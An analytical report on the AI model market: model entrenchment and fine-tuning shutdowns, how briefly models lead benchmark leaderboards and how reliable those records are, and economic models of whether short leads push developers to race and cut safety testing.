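Total download counts are limited evidence that old models persist, because they include every download since release and much of the traffic comes from software. In May 2026 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, nearly two years old, still had the most total downloads of any model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 152.4 million.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They found that old programs keep downloading old models that nobody uses. For example, the automated tests of vLLM, a popular program for running models, download a small 2022 model from Meta each time they run. To remove such traffic, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model is less than a year old. The filtered counts better show which models are newly popular,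 but they also exclude people who deliberately keep using an older model, so neither the raw nor the filtered counts can measure entrenchment.

Download counts can indicate which developers lead, and the leaders have changed often. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025. Downloads became much less concentrated after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted, but concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

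Stable Diffusion is also the best example of an ecosystem that seems to keep users on an older model. Version 1.5 dates from 2022, but a copy that volunteers re-uploaded in 2024 became the second most downloaded of all the models posted in the following year, just behind DeepSeek's R1. Hobbyists had made large libraries of adapters for it, each adding an artistic style or a character. Anyone who uses the model can use those adapters, so a user who leaves gives up other people's work too. A company's adapter for sorting its own insurance claims is of no use to anyone else, so shared adapters should entrench a base model much more than private ones. Even so, by 2025 the model with the most direct derivatives on Hugging Face was a newer image generator, FLUX.1-dev.

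Software tools now tie users less closely to older models. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries that convert new models into the formats people's software already uses. Three of these groups accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of recent models. A developer whose program runs Llama can often load a converted Qwen model by changing one line, but still has to retrain the adapter.

A model can also be heavily used without having many derivatives. DeepSeek had only about 6,000 by Hugging Face's count but led open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2 per cent of that use by January. Most people who pay for a large open-weight model through an API use it without fine-tuning, so the adapters available for it do little to attract or keep them.

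Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* argued early in 2026 that overtaking Qwen in adoption that year looked impossible. The 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through July support this so far. But a developer could have made much the same forecast about Llama in August 2024, and Llama lost its lead in new derivatives within a year.

### What happens to tuned versions of closed models

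A customer can keep a fine-tuned open-weight model indefinitely, but not a fine-tuned closed one. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as their base models, according to its list of planned shutdowns.

Many customers who fine-tuned OpenAI's models will soon lose access to their tuned versions. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its general policy is to give at least six for widely available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists five models that customers could fine-tune, and three of them will shut down in January. OpenAI first offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o in August 2024, so even the earliest tuned versions will have lasted less than two and a half years.

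When OpenAI shut down its older GPT-3 models in January 2024, it told customers to fine-tune replacements on its new base models. Customers can't repeat the work on a newer OpenAI model this time, because OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in May 2026. New customers lost access immediately, and customers who had not used a tuned model for 60 days lost it in July. Nobody will be able to start a training job after 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down. OpenAI recommends an untuned model, GPT-6 Luna, as the replacement. It also offers some developers dedicated capacity to keep an old model running, which they arrange through its sales team.

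Microsoft's cloud customers can keep using their tuned models for longer. In a post on its developer blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft promises to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, and those of GPT-4.1 for a year after the base model retires. OpenAI is shutting down the same models, so the difference is a commercial choice, not a technical limit. According to the post, "hundreds of customers" had used trillions of tokens with tuned versions of the two GPT-4o models, which is heavy use by a small number of firms.

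Fine-tuning also stops tying a customer to the company once the tuned model is due to shut down. Suppose training and testing a tuned model costs $40,000 with any supplier, and the other work of changing supplier costs $20,000. Before a shutdown is scheduled, leaving costs $60,000 and staying costs nothing. Afterward, the customer has to spend $40,000 on a new tuned model even to stay, so leaving costs only $20,000 more.

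OpenAI's customers have an even stronger reason to consider other suppliers, because staying means giving up fine-tuning. Sawers (2026) notes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that Google still offers it for Gemini and that Amazon's cloud offers it for Claude. Customers can also tune an open-weight model, which avoids another forced move. Those who kept their training examples can reuse them with any of these options. There are no figures yet on how many customers will leave OpenAI and how many will stay and rely on better prompts.

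### Whether customers still need to fine-tune

OpenAI says it is closing the service because most customers no longer need it. In an email that Sawers quotes, it told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, that prompts are now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI has its own reasons to favour this view, since running old models for a small group of customers uses chips that it could use for new ones. But the Sinhala result shows the same effect on a small scale, and large firms told Wang and colleagues that they were also moving away from fine-tuning.

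A long prompt can do much of what an adapter does. A customer can put instructions, reference documents and dozens of worked examples into each request, and can quickly try the same text on another model. The text may need rewriting, but unlike an adapter, it remains readable and useful after the original model is gone.

Fine-tuning can save money by shortening prompts. A customer who sends a million requests a month and cuts each prompt from 5,000 tokens to 500 saves $4,500 a month at $1 per million tokens. If the price falls to 10 cents, the saving drops to $450 a month, which might not cover training and testing a new version every year. Falling prices therefore weaken one of the main reasons to fine-tune, at least for customers of this size.

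There are still other reasons to fine-tune. According to OpenAI's guide, fine-tuning can use more examples than fit into a single request, avoids sending sensitive examples every time, and can make a small, cheap model good enough for one particular job. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, wrote that a few specialised firms, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, were training models more than ever. These firms have their own research teams and train continuously on data from their products. Although they have the most invested in fine-tuning, they are probably not the most tied to an old base model, because they already have a process for training the next one. A small firm that paid a consultant for one tuned model in 2024 and has since lost the data would find it much harder to switch.

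According to Voss, most other developers now put their effort into the "harness", the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and feedback. That makes it easier to change models in principle, but *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues that AI companies are training their models to work best in the companies' own harnesses. It cites the programmer Mario Zechner, who had trouble getting GPT to behave as he wanted in Pi, an open-source harness. This is one anecdote, but if the pattern is general, customers who rely on a company's harness will find it harder to leave that company. They can still upgrade easily, because the company can train each new model for the same harness, whereas a customer who fine-tunes a model is tied to one version because the adapter fits only that version.

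## How long a technical lead lasts

A rival's better model is worth switching to only if it stays better for long enough. Since early 2024, the model with the highest score on general benchmarks has typically kept first place for about seven weeks. Companies have often stayed first for much longer, because the next model to take the lead was frequently their own.

### Who has led

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Demirer and colleagues used it to track the best available model from October 2022 to December 2025. They report that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year, with scores of 0.08 and 0.24, before Claude and Gemini models briefly led in 2024. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, then raised the top score by about as much as GPT-4 had. After o1, the leading model changed more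 often, with smaller gains in the top score.

A year looks too long for GPT-3.5's lead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and released GPT-4 the following March, so GPT-3.5 can have led for only about four months. A year-long lead for GPT-4 is better supported. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI bases on more than 50 benchmarks, for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. None of the 17 models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026, held it for 100 days.

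The table below groups the leaders by company, using the scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. Epoch's datasets give two dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, six days apart, and the table uses the earlier one.

| Company in first place | From | Until | Days | Its leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
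| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
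| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | at least 1 September 2026 | 84 or more | Claude Fable 5 |

Eight of the 17 changes of leading model after GPT-4 replaced one OpenAI model with another. From when GPT-4 lost the lead until September 2026, OpenAI was in first place on 72 per cent of days, Anthropic on 23 per cent and Google on 5 per cent. No other company led. Counting leading models therefore overstates how open the top of the field was.

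The six models that followed GPT-4 led for 65 days on average, and the next ten for 44. The decline did not continue with Claude Fable 5, which had already led for 84 days by the end of the data.

A company can stay in first place while rivals match its earlier models, so it is also useful to measure how long another company takes to equal a given score. This took the full 352 days for GPT-4, but 98 days for o1, 103 for GPT-5, 126 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 96 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 47 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The exception is o3, whose score no rival passed for 216 days, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of it after 84. Since GPT-4, a lead over every other company has usually lasted three or four months. Open-weight models take about as long to catch up with closed ones. In Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, the average delay since January 2026 is four months, compared with three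 between 2023 and October 2025.

### A faster rotation on other leaderboards

The lead on Artificial Analysis' index has passed between companies more quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place when it came out in November 2025, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. By January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 50 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead in early February and held it for at most two weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro then beat it by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

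Neither of those February leaders ever came first on Epoch's index, where OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was 1.6 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two organisations' rankings probably differ because they use different tests, and a company that is ahead in one kind of work may be behind in another. The expensive "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models make up five of the leaders on Epoch's list, but they don't explain the difference. Leaving them out changes none of the dates in the table, because OpenAI's ordinary versions would have led at the same times.

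Anthropic then held first place on Artificial Analysis' index through most of the summer of 2026 with a series of models. Claude Opus 4.8 led for about a week, as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports, before Claude Fable 5 replaced it on 9 June. Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. On 9 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied Fable 5.1 at about 40 per cent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

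FutureSearch noted that summer that Google's best models were roughly 15 points behind the leaders and outside the top 15 entries. On 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. It led for at most 20 days, because both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had passed it by 17 November. The next day, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, third behind those two. A company's position in one season is evidently a poor guide to its position in the next, at least for a company with Google's resources.

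Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Aigazine, a small news site, reports Arena's analysis of every leader since mid-2023. The average leader now stays first for about 35 days, leaves the top five within five months and leaves the top ten in around seven. The investor Tunguz (2026) gives a similar average of 41 days for frontier models.

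### How far to trust these records

Many of these leads are too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top by scoring 126.51 to GPT-4's 126.19, but both scores fall within Epoch's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4, which ran from 120.78 to 130.06. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a one-point lead equals about 26 days of progress, and the intervals for recent leaders extend about three points either side.

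If a model counted as the new leader only when it beat the last recognised leader by at least two points, OpenAI would have led without a break from March 2023 until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and again from December 2025 to at least September 2026. Anthropic would never have led. Much of the apparent rotation therefore comes from counting tiny differences. This rule has its own bias, since it favours whichever company reaches a level first, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI was really ahead all that time.

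Organisations also recalculate their scores, which can change which model led in the past. In Epoch's data from early July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.29 points. By September, new test results had put Fable 5 ahead by 0.77 points, with its lead backdated to 9 June.

Artificial Analysis changes its tests more often, with larger effects on scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September 2026, the highest score the company had measured, and 53 eight days later. The score fell because Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced some tests with harder ones and doubled the weight of private tests, whose questions AI companies can't see, to 40 per cent.

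The same revisions helped GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis at first found that it performed similarly to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. After the revision of 4 September, Astra was four points ahead of Sol and in second place. After Artificial Analysis swapped in two more tests, it was six points ahead and joint first. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, therefore records the date and index version with every score. The new tests may well be better, but nobody can measure how long a lead lasts by combining scores from different versions.

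These revisions are hard to avoid because tests become less useful over time. When nearly every leading model answers nearly every question, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Artificial Analysis dropped three standard tests in January 2026, according to VentureBeat, and in September it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real faults in software, became less useful for other reasons. OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recounts.

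Faulty questions can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test accepts only one of several correct answers on a tenth of its questions. A model that solves every question in its own way scores about 90 per cent, while a weaker model that has memorised the accepted answers can score 95.

**Selective submission** is a particular problem for Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, which could be enough to take first place.

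Another of the paper's complaints, according to Willison's summary, is that Arena entered models from a few companies, most notably Google and OpenAI, in far more contests than others, which gave those companies more data to learn from. The paper also reports that Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, with open ones affected most. Arena replied that its rules are meant to stop companies from just reporting their best score from testing. If Arena scores the released version on fresh votes, that removes most of the luck, but a company still has the advantage of having tuned its model to voters' tastes over many attempts.

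Epoch AI's index has a milder form of the same weakness, because it includes some scores that developers report for their own models. Epoch acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results, and it tries to limit the bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

Public records also leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until 117 days later. If the December version was as good as the one released in April, OpenAI was ahead throughout Google's 22-day lead in the table, and Google led only among released models. In 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 from the public, so outsiders couldn't test it independently, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it came first. Customers can only choose among released models, but the public record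 of which company leads in research may be months out of date.

Even a released model's score may partly reflect the work of older models. When Claude Fable 5's safety system flags a request, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Artificial Analysis's tests of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 handled roughly 8 per cent of the tasks. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that older Claude models wrote about 4 per cent of the output.

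### Scale and the falling price of a given ability

Some economists expect leads to get longer. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition among the leading developers but argues that economies of scale could concentrate the market over time. The full argument for longer leads has four premises. Training costs keep rising, and the company with the most customers can spread them over the most sales. That company can also reserve the most computing power. Its users supply data that improves its next model. Finally, its best models speed up its own research. If all four hold, a company's current lead makes it more likely to stay ahead.

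The first premise rests on simple arithmetic. Training a model costs the same whether one customer uses it or a million, so the cost per token is

cost per token = training cost ÷ tokens sold + running cost per token

Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on training and pay 20 cents per million tokens to run their models. One sells 2,000 trillion tokens over the model's life and the other sells 400 trillion. Training adds 50 cents per million tokens for the larger company and $2.50 for the smaller, bringing their total costs to 70 cents and $2.70. The larger company can profit by charging $1 per million tokens, but the smaller would lose money at that price.

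The cost of training explains why few companies can compete at the frontier, but not why the same one should stay ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic each earn at least $10 billion a quarter, and Google can pay for Gemini out of its search business. Once several companies can afford the next training run, its cost no longer determines which of them leads. A model that leads for only seven weeks also has little time to recover its training cost by charging a premium.

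The price of any given ability falls too fast for a premium to last. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year, or by half roughly every three and a quarter months. A rival that takes three months to match a leading model can therefore expect to do it at about half the original cost.

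Some costs have fallen even faster. Answering a PhD-level science question with 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost had fallen about 1,000-fold since 2023 for models that were state of the art then, or about 16-fold a year if the fall took two and a half years. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. OpenAI made both models, so even a company that keeps its lead has to keep lowering the price of performance it has already achieved.

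These figures mostly cover the cost of using a model, though, and are a poor guide to the cost of training the next one. Prices for the top models have risen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 launched at double the price of Anthropic's previous best model for a 5.7 per cent higher score, and GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Falling costs shorten the time in which a leader can profit from an advance, but they do much less to help a newcomer produce the next one. They therefore weaken a single leader more than the leading group.

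### Computing power that companies have reserved

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year. Chips, electricity and data centres are scarce, so rivals can't buy the capacity that one company has reserved. A company with more capacity can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers.

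Whether this lengthens leads depends on how unequal the reservations are. If three companies each reserve ten times more computing power, all of them can train larger models and none has gained on the others. Computing power alone did not keep Google in front. Google designs its own AI chips and has owned large data centres for years, yet it fell 15 points behind in the summer of 2026. Its computing power may have helped it return to first place in October, which a poorer company in the same position probably couldn't have done.

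The commitments can also weaken the company that made them, because it must pay for the computing capacity even if its customers leave. In the quarter before the disclosure, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Long-term reservations should reduce the need for such contracts, but if growth stalls, a rival with fewer commitments could cut prices more easily.

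### Data from users, and distillation

A company with many users can see where its model fails and use that to train the next one, which should attract more users. This effect should be strongest for coding agents, because the user's project shows whether the code worked. But ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, and Anthropic still led both indices in the summer of 2026. A billion casual conversations may be less useful for training than a few million programming sessions. AI companies also generally promise business customers not to train on their data unless they agree.

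Rivals can also train their own models on the leader's answers to copy part of what it has learned. This method, called distillation, requires only access to the leading model. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $250,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Those answers reflect much of what the leader gained from its users, hired experts and experiments, so a rival can benefit from that data without having it.

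On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal.

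People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Epoch AI estimates that this gap has averaged seven months since 2023. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described distillation as one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. All of these sources have a stake in the answer. American officials want support for tighter controls, and people close to the Chinese companies would rather credit the companies' engineers. A fair test would compare similar models trained with and without American models' outputs, but no developer has published one at this scale.

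However much distillation helps followers stay close to the leader, it can't explain why the leader changes. A model trained to imitate another's answers usually ends up somewhat behind it, and a company can't copy a score that nobody has reached yet. To overtake the leader, followers need something of their own, such as a better training method, more computing power or better data for a particular kind of work.

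The leading company can protect its lead by limiting access to a model or hiding the model's reasoning. Not releasing its best model at all is the most effective protection, but an unreleased model brings in no sales. Withholding a model is easier if it is valuable inside the company, for example in research.

### Research done by AI

If the best models speed up AI research, the company that owns them can improve faster than its rivals. How its lead then develops depends on two rates:

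yearly change in lead = extra progress from better models − progress rivals make by copying

Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Suppose a company is two points ahead and its better models make its research 10 per cent faster, which adds 1.4 points a year. If rivals recover one point a year by copying, the lead grows to 2.4 points after a year. If they recover two, it shrinks to 1.4. A larger lead may also widen the difference in research speed, which can extend the lead further. Because AI can speed up research at every company, growth in the lead depends on the leader's extra speed adding more points than rivals recover by copying.

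Some evidence suggests that work inside the leading companies has become faster. Epoch AI examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which Codex developers merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. This is a large increase, but it covers only programming on one product. Better code doesn't necessarily mean better research ideas, and programmers at rival companies have strong coding agents too.

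That last point weakens the argument as long as companies sell their best models. When Anthropic releases Claude, engineers at other companies can use a model almost as good as the best one available to Anthropic's own staff. A company then gains an advantage in research speed only from models it has not released, and only until rivals have something similar.

Ideas also spread through publications. In 2024, OpenAI kept the details of o1's training private. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which came out 130 days after o1-mini and beat it on Epoch's index. DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model to reason, so other developers could learn from a working example.

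Researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers, and Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed, Meta hired researchers from several leading companies for a new laboratory. Llama 4 Maverick had been 11.6 points behind the leader on Epoch's index at its release in April 2025. A year later, the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was 6 points behind, even though the leaders had improved too. Meta also spent heavily on computing power, so the hires don't account for all of its progress.

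These channels could narrow if AI systems come to do most of the research. Rivals can't hire away a model that has made a discovery, or distil one that its owner keeps private. Fewer people would need to understand the newest methods, so fewer could take that knowledge elsewhere. AI-run research is the most serious argument for longer leads because it could cut off the copying that has kept them short, whereas the other three premises describe advantages that several rich companies can share. The benchmark record up to late 2026 shows no sign of longer leads yet, since rivals needed only 47 days to match GPT-5.5 Pro and at most 20 to overtake Gemini 4 Carbon. But that record covers only released models, so it would miss a growing private lead.

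### Frequent changes of leader within a closed group

Short technical leads haven't brought in many new makers of closed models. Demirer and colleagues counted ten on OpenRouter in both April and December 2025, while the number of makers with open-weight models reached 75. They interpret the constant number as a sign of a maturing market in which new closed developers have less to gain. The count is good evidence that no new closed developer entered during those eight months. But because it is cumulative, it wouldn't fall if a developer gave up, so it doesn't show whether all ten remained serious competitors.

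The companies that have joined or rejoined the race since then show that catching up takes more than knowing how a leading laboratory works. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, stopped publishing the weights of its best models with Muse Spark in April 2026, and by September Artificial Analysis ranked it third among all developers. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff, released its first Inkling models in July 2026. The better of the two scored 150.17 on Epoch's index, 12.3 points below Claude Fable 5, a gap of more than ten months at the recent pace of progress.

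A well-funded rival can catch up with a leading AI company in three or four months, perhaps because methods, staff and model outputs spread quickly, so no member of the leading group stays safely ahead of the others. Money seems to spread less easily, and companies without tens of billions of dollars to spend can follow the same methods and still reach the leaders' level only after the leaders have moved further ahead.

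## Whether fast turnover makes AI companies race harder

A company that expects to lead for only a few months has to decide how soon to replace its own model and how long to test the replacement first. If short leads mean that a company loses a lot with every week of testing, frequent changes of leader could push companies to take more risks. The strength of that pressure depends on what a company loses by coming second.

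### Who gains more from building the successor

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a firm in a competitive market, because profits from a new product would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. Economists later named this the replacement effect. Arrow called existing monopoly power "a strong disincentive to further innovation", in a passage that the Minneapolis Fed quotes.

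Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from the only product in a market, and a successor would earn a monopolist $160 million. An entrant that builds the successor and takes the whole market gains $160 million. The incumbent gains only $60 million by building it, because it gives up the $100 million from the old product. The entrant should therefore be willing to spend more on research.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the incumbent may lose much of its $100 million anyway, if an entrant gets the successor first. Suppose the entrant would then earn $60 million from the new product, leaving the incumbent with $50 million from the old one. If the incumbent can keep the entrant out by getting the successor first, for example with a patent, it earns $160 million instead of $50 million. That is a gain of $110 million, compared with $60 million for the entrant,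 so now the incumbent should spend more. The same holds whenever one monopolist would earn more than two competitors combined.

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the entrant was certain to get the successor if the incumbent didn't. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty can reverse their result. Research may fail, and until somebody succeeds, the incumbent keeps its $100 million and has less reason to hurry. In a simplified version of her argument, *q* is the probability that the entrant succeeds if the incumbent does not:

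incumbent's gain = (1 − q) × 60 + q × (160 − what it would earn after the entrant's success)

If the entrant would take the whole market, the incumbent would earn nothing afterwards, so its gain is 60 + 100q, which is less than the entrant's 160 unless the entrant is certain to succeed. If the two would share the market, the incumbent's gain is 60 + 50q, which is more than the entrant's 60 if the entrant has any chance of succeeding. This agrees with *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, which summarizes Reinganum's work as finding that pre-emption can dominate only when the innovation is "nondrastic", meaning that the old product keeps some of its market.

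For frontier AI, *q* is close to 1, because a rival usually matches a leading model within three or four months. An old model will soon lose users whatever its maker does, so the maker loses little by replacing it. Fast turnover therefore removes the main commercial reason for an established company to go slowly, and companies do often replace their own leading models.

Fast turnover also makes each release less valuable. No patent stops Google or OpenAI from releasing a model as good as the latest Claude. If a successor holds off the entrant for only three months, a gain of $110 million a year comes to $27.5 million. Companies then release more often but gain less from each release, so fast turnover doesn't obviously make them race harder.

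### A race in which precautions slow a team down

These theories explain how much a company will spend on a successor, but not how carefully it will work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully teams work when *n* of them compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.

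The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A company can have high enmity in this sense without ill will, if it believes that its rivals would handle powerful AI badly.

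The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Gain and loss balance when

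(ε ÷ µ) × s × e = ε ÷ n, which gives s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. When µ and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.25 in a four-team race.

When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 1, it accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster if its lead is 0.6 and a 90 per cent chance if its lead is 0.1. If it took more precautions with the smaller lead, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake.

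The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity between them and more knowledge of capabilities usually raise the danger. But if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of many teams is seldom weak. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little relative to cutting corners.

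The teams would be better off if they could all agree to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's average payoff when everybody knows everything. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the average payoff is 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. But a team that took full precautions alone could lose to a slightly weaker rival that took fewer.

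The size of these percentages depends on arbitrary units, so only their direction is useful. The model also has a single finish line, whereas AI companies release new AI models repeatedly and usually lose only some sales when they come second. The model fits better if one company's AI might soon improve itself so quickly that the others never catch up.

### What public leaderboards do

Companies test their own models anyway, so a leaderboard mostly adds knowledge of their rivals. In the table, this is the move from the middle column to the last, which adds about eight percentage points of risk with two determined rivals and almost nothing with five. Real leaderboards probably add even less risk, because many leads are smaller than the margin of error and unreleased models don't appear. Leaderboards may matter more through their effect on customers and investors, who can turn a one-point difference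 into sales, so that companies lose more by coming second.

Other models lead to the opposite conclusion about information. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their results, the firms can keep racing for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Hidden capabilities probably have this effect because a firm can't tell whether its rival has slowed down too.

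In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so knowledge of rivals can only help it decide how much risk to take. Companies that compete repeatedly can also use that knowledge to reward restraint, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's set-up more like the AI market. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder. But a leaderboard is poor evidence of restraint, because a company that has stopped releasing models may still be training them. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would know more about whether training had stopped.

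### From short leads to less testing

The argument that fast turnover makes AI more dangerous is that leads are short, so companies cut testing to avoid losing customers through delays. The claim that leads are short is well supported, since the top model on general benchmarks typically stays there for about seven weeks.

The second claim is only partly right. In Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey, 11 per cent of customers had changed supplier within a year, or about 1.3 per cent every six weeks. Even if a six-week delay tripled that rate, the delayed company would lose only an extra 2.5 per cent of its customers.

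A delay costs more in new business. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which is about 19 per cent every six weeks. A company that missed half of that six-week growth would forgo nearly a tenth of its current revenue. Much of the loss would last if the new customers who went to its rivals stayed there.

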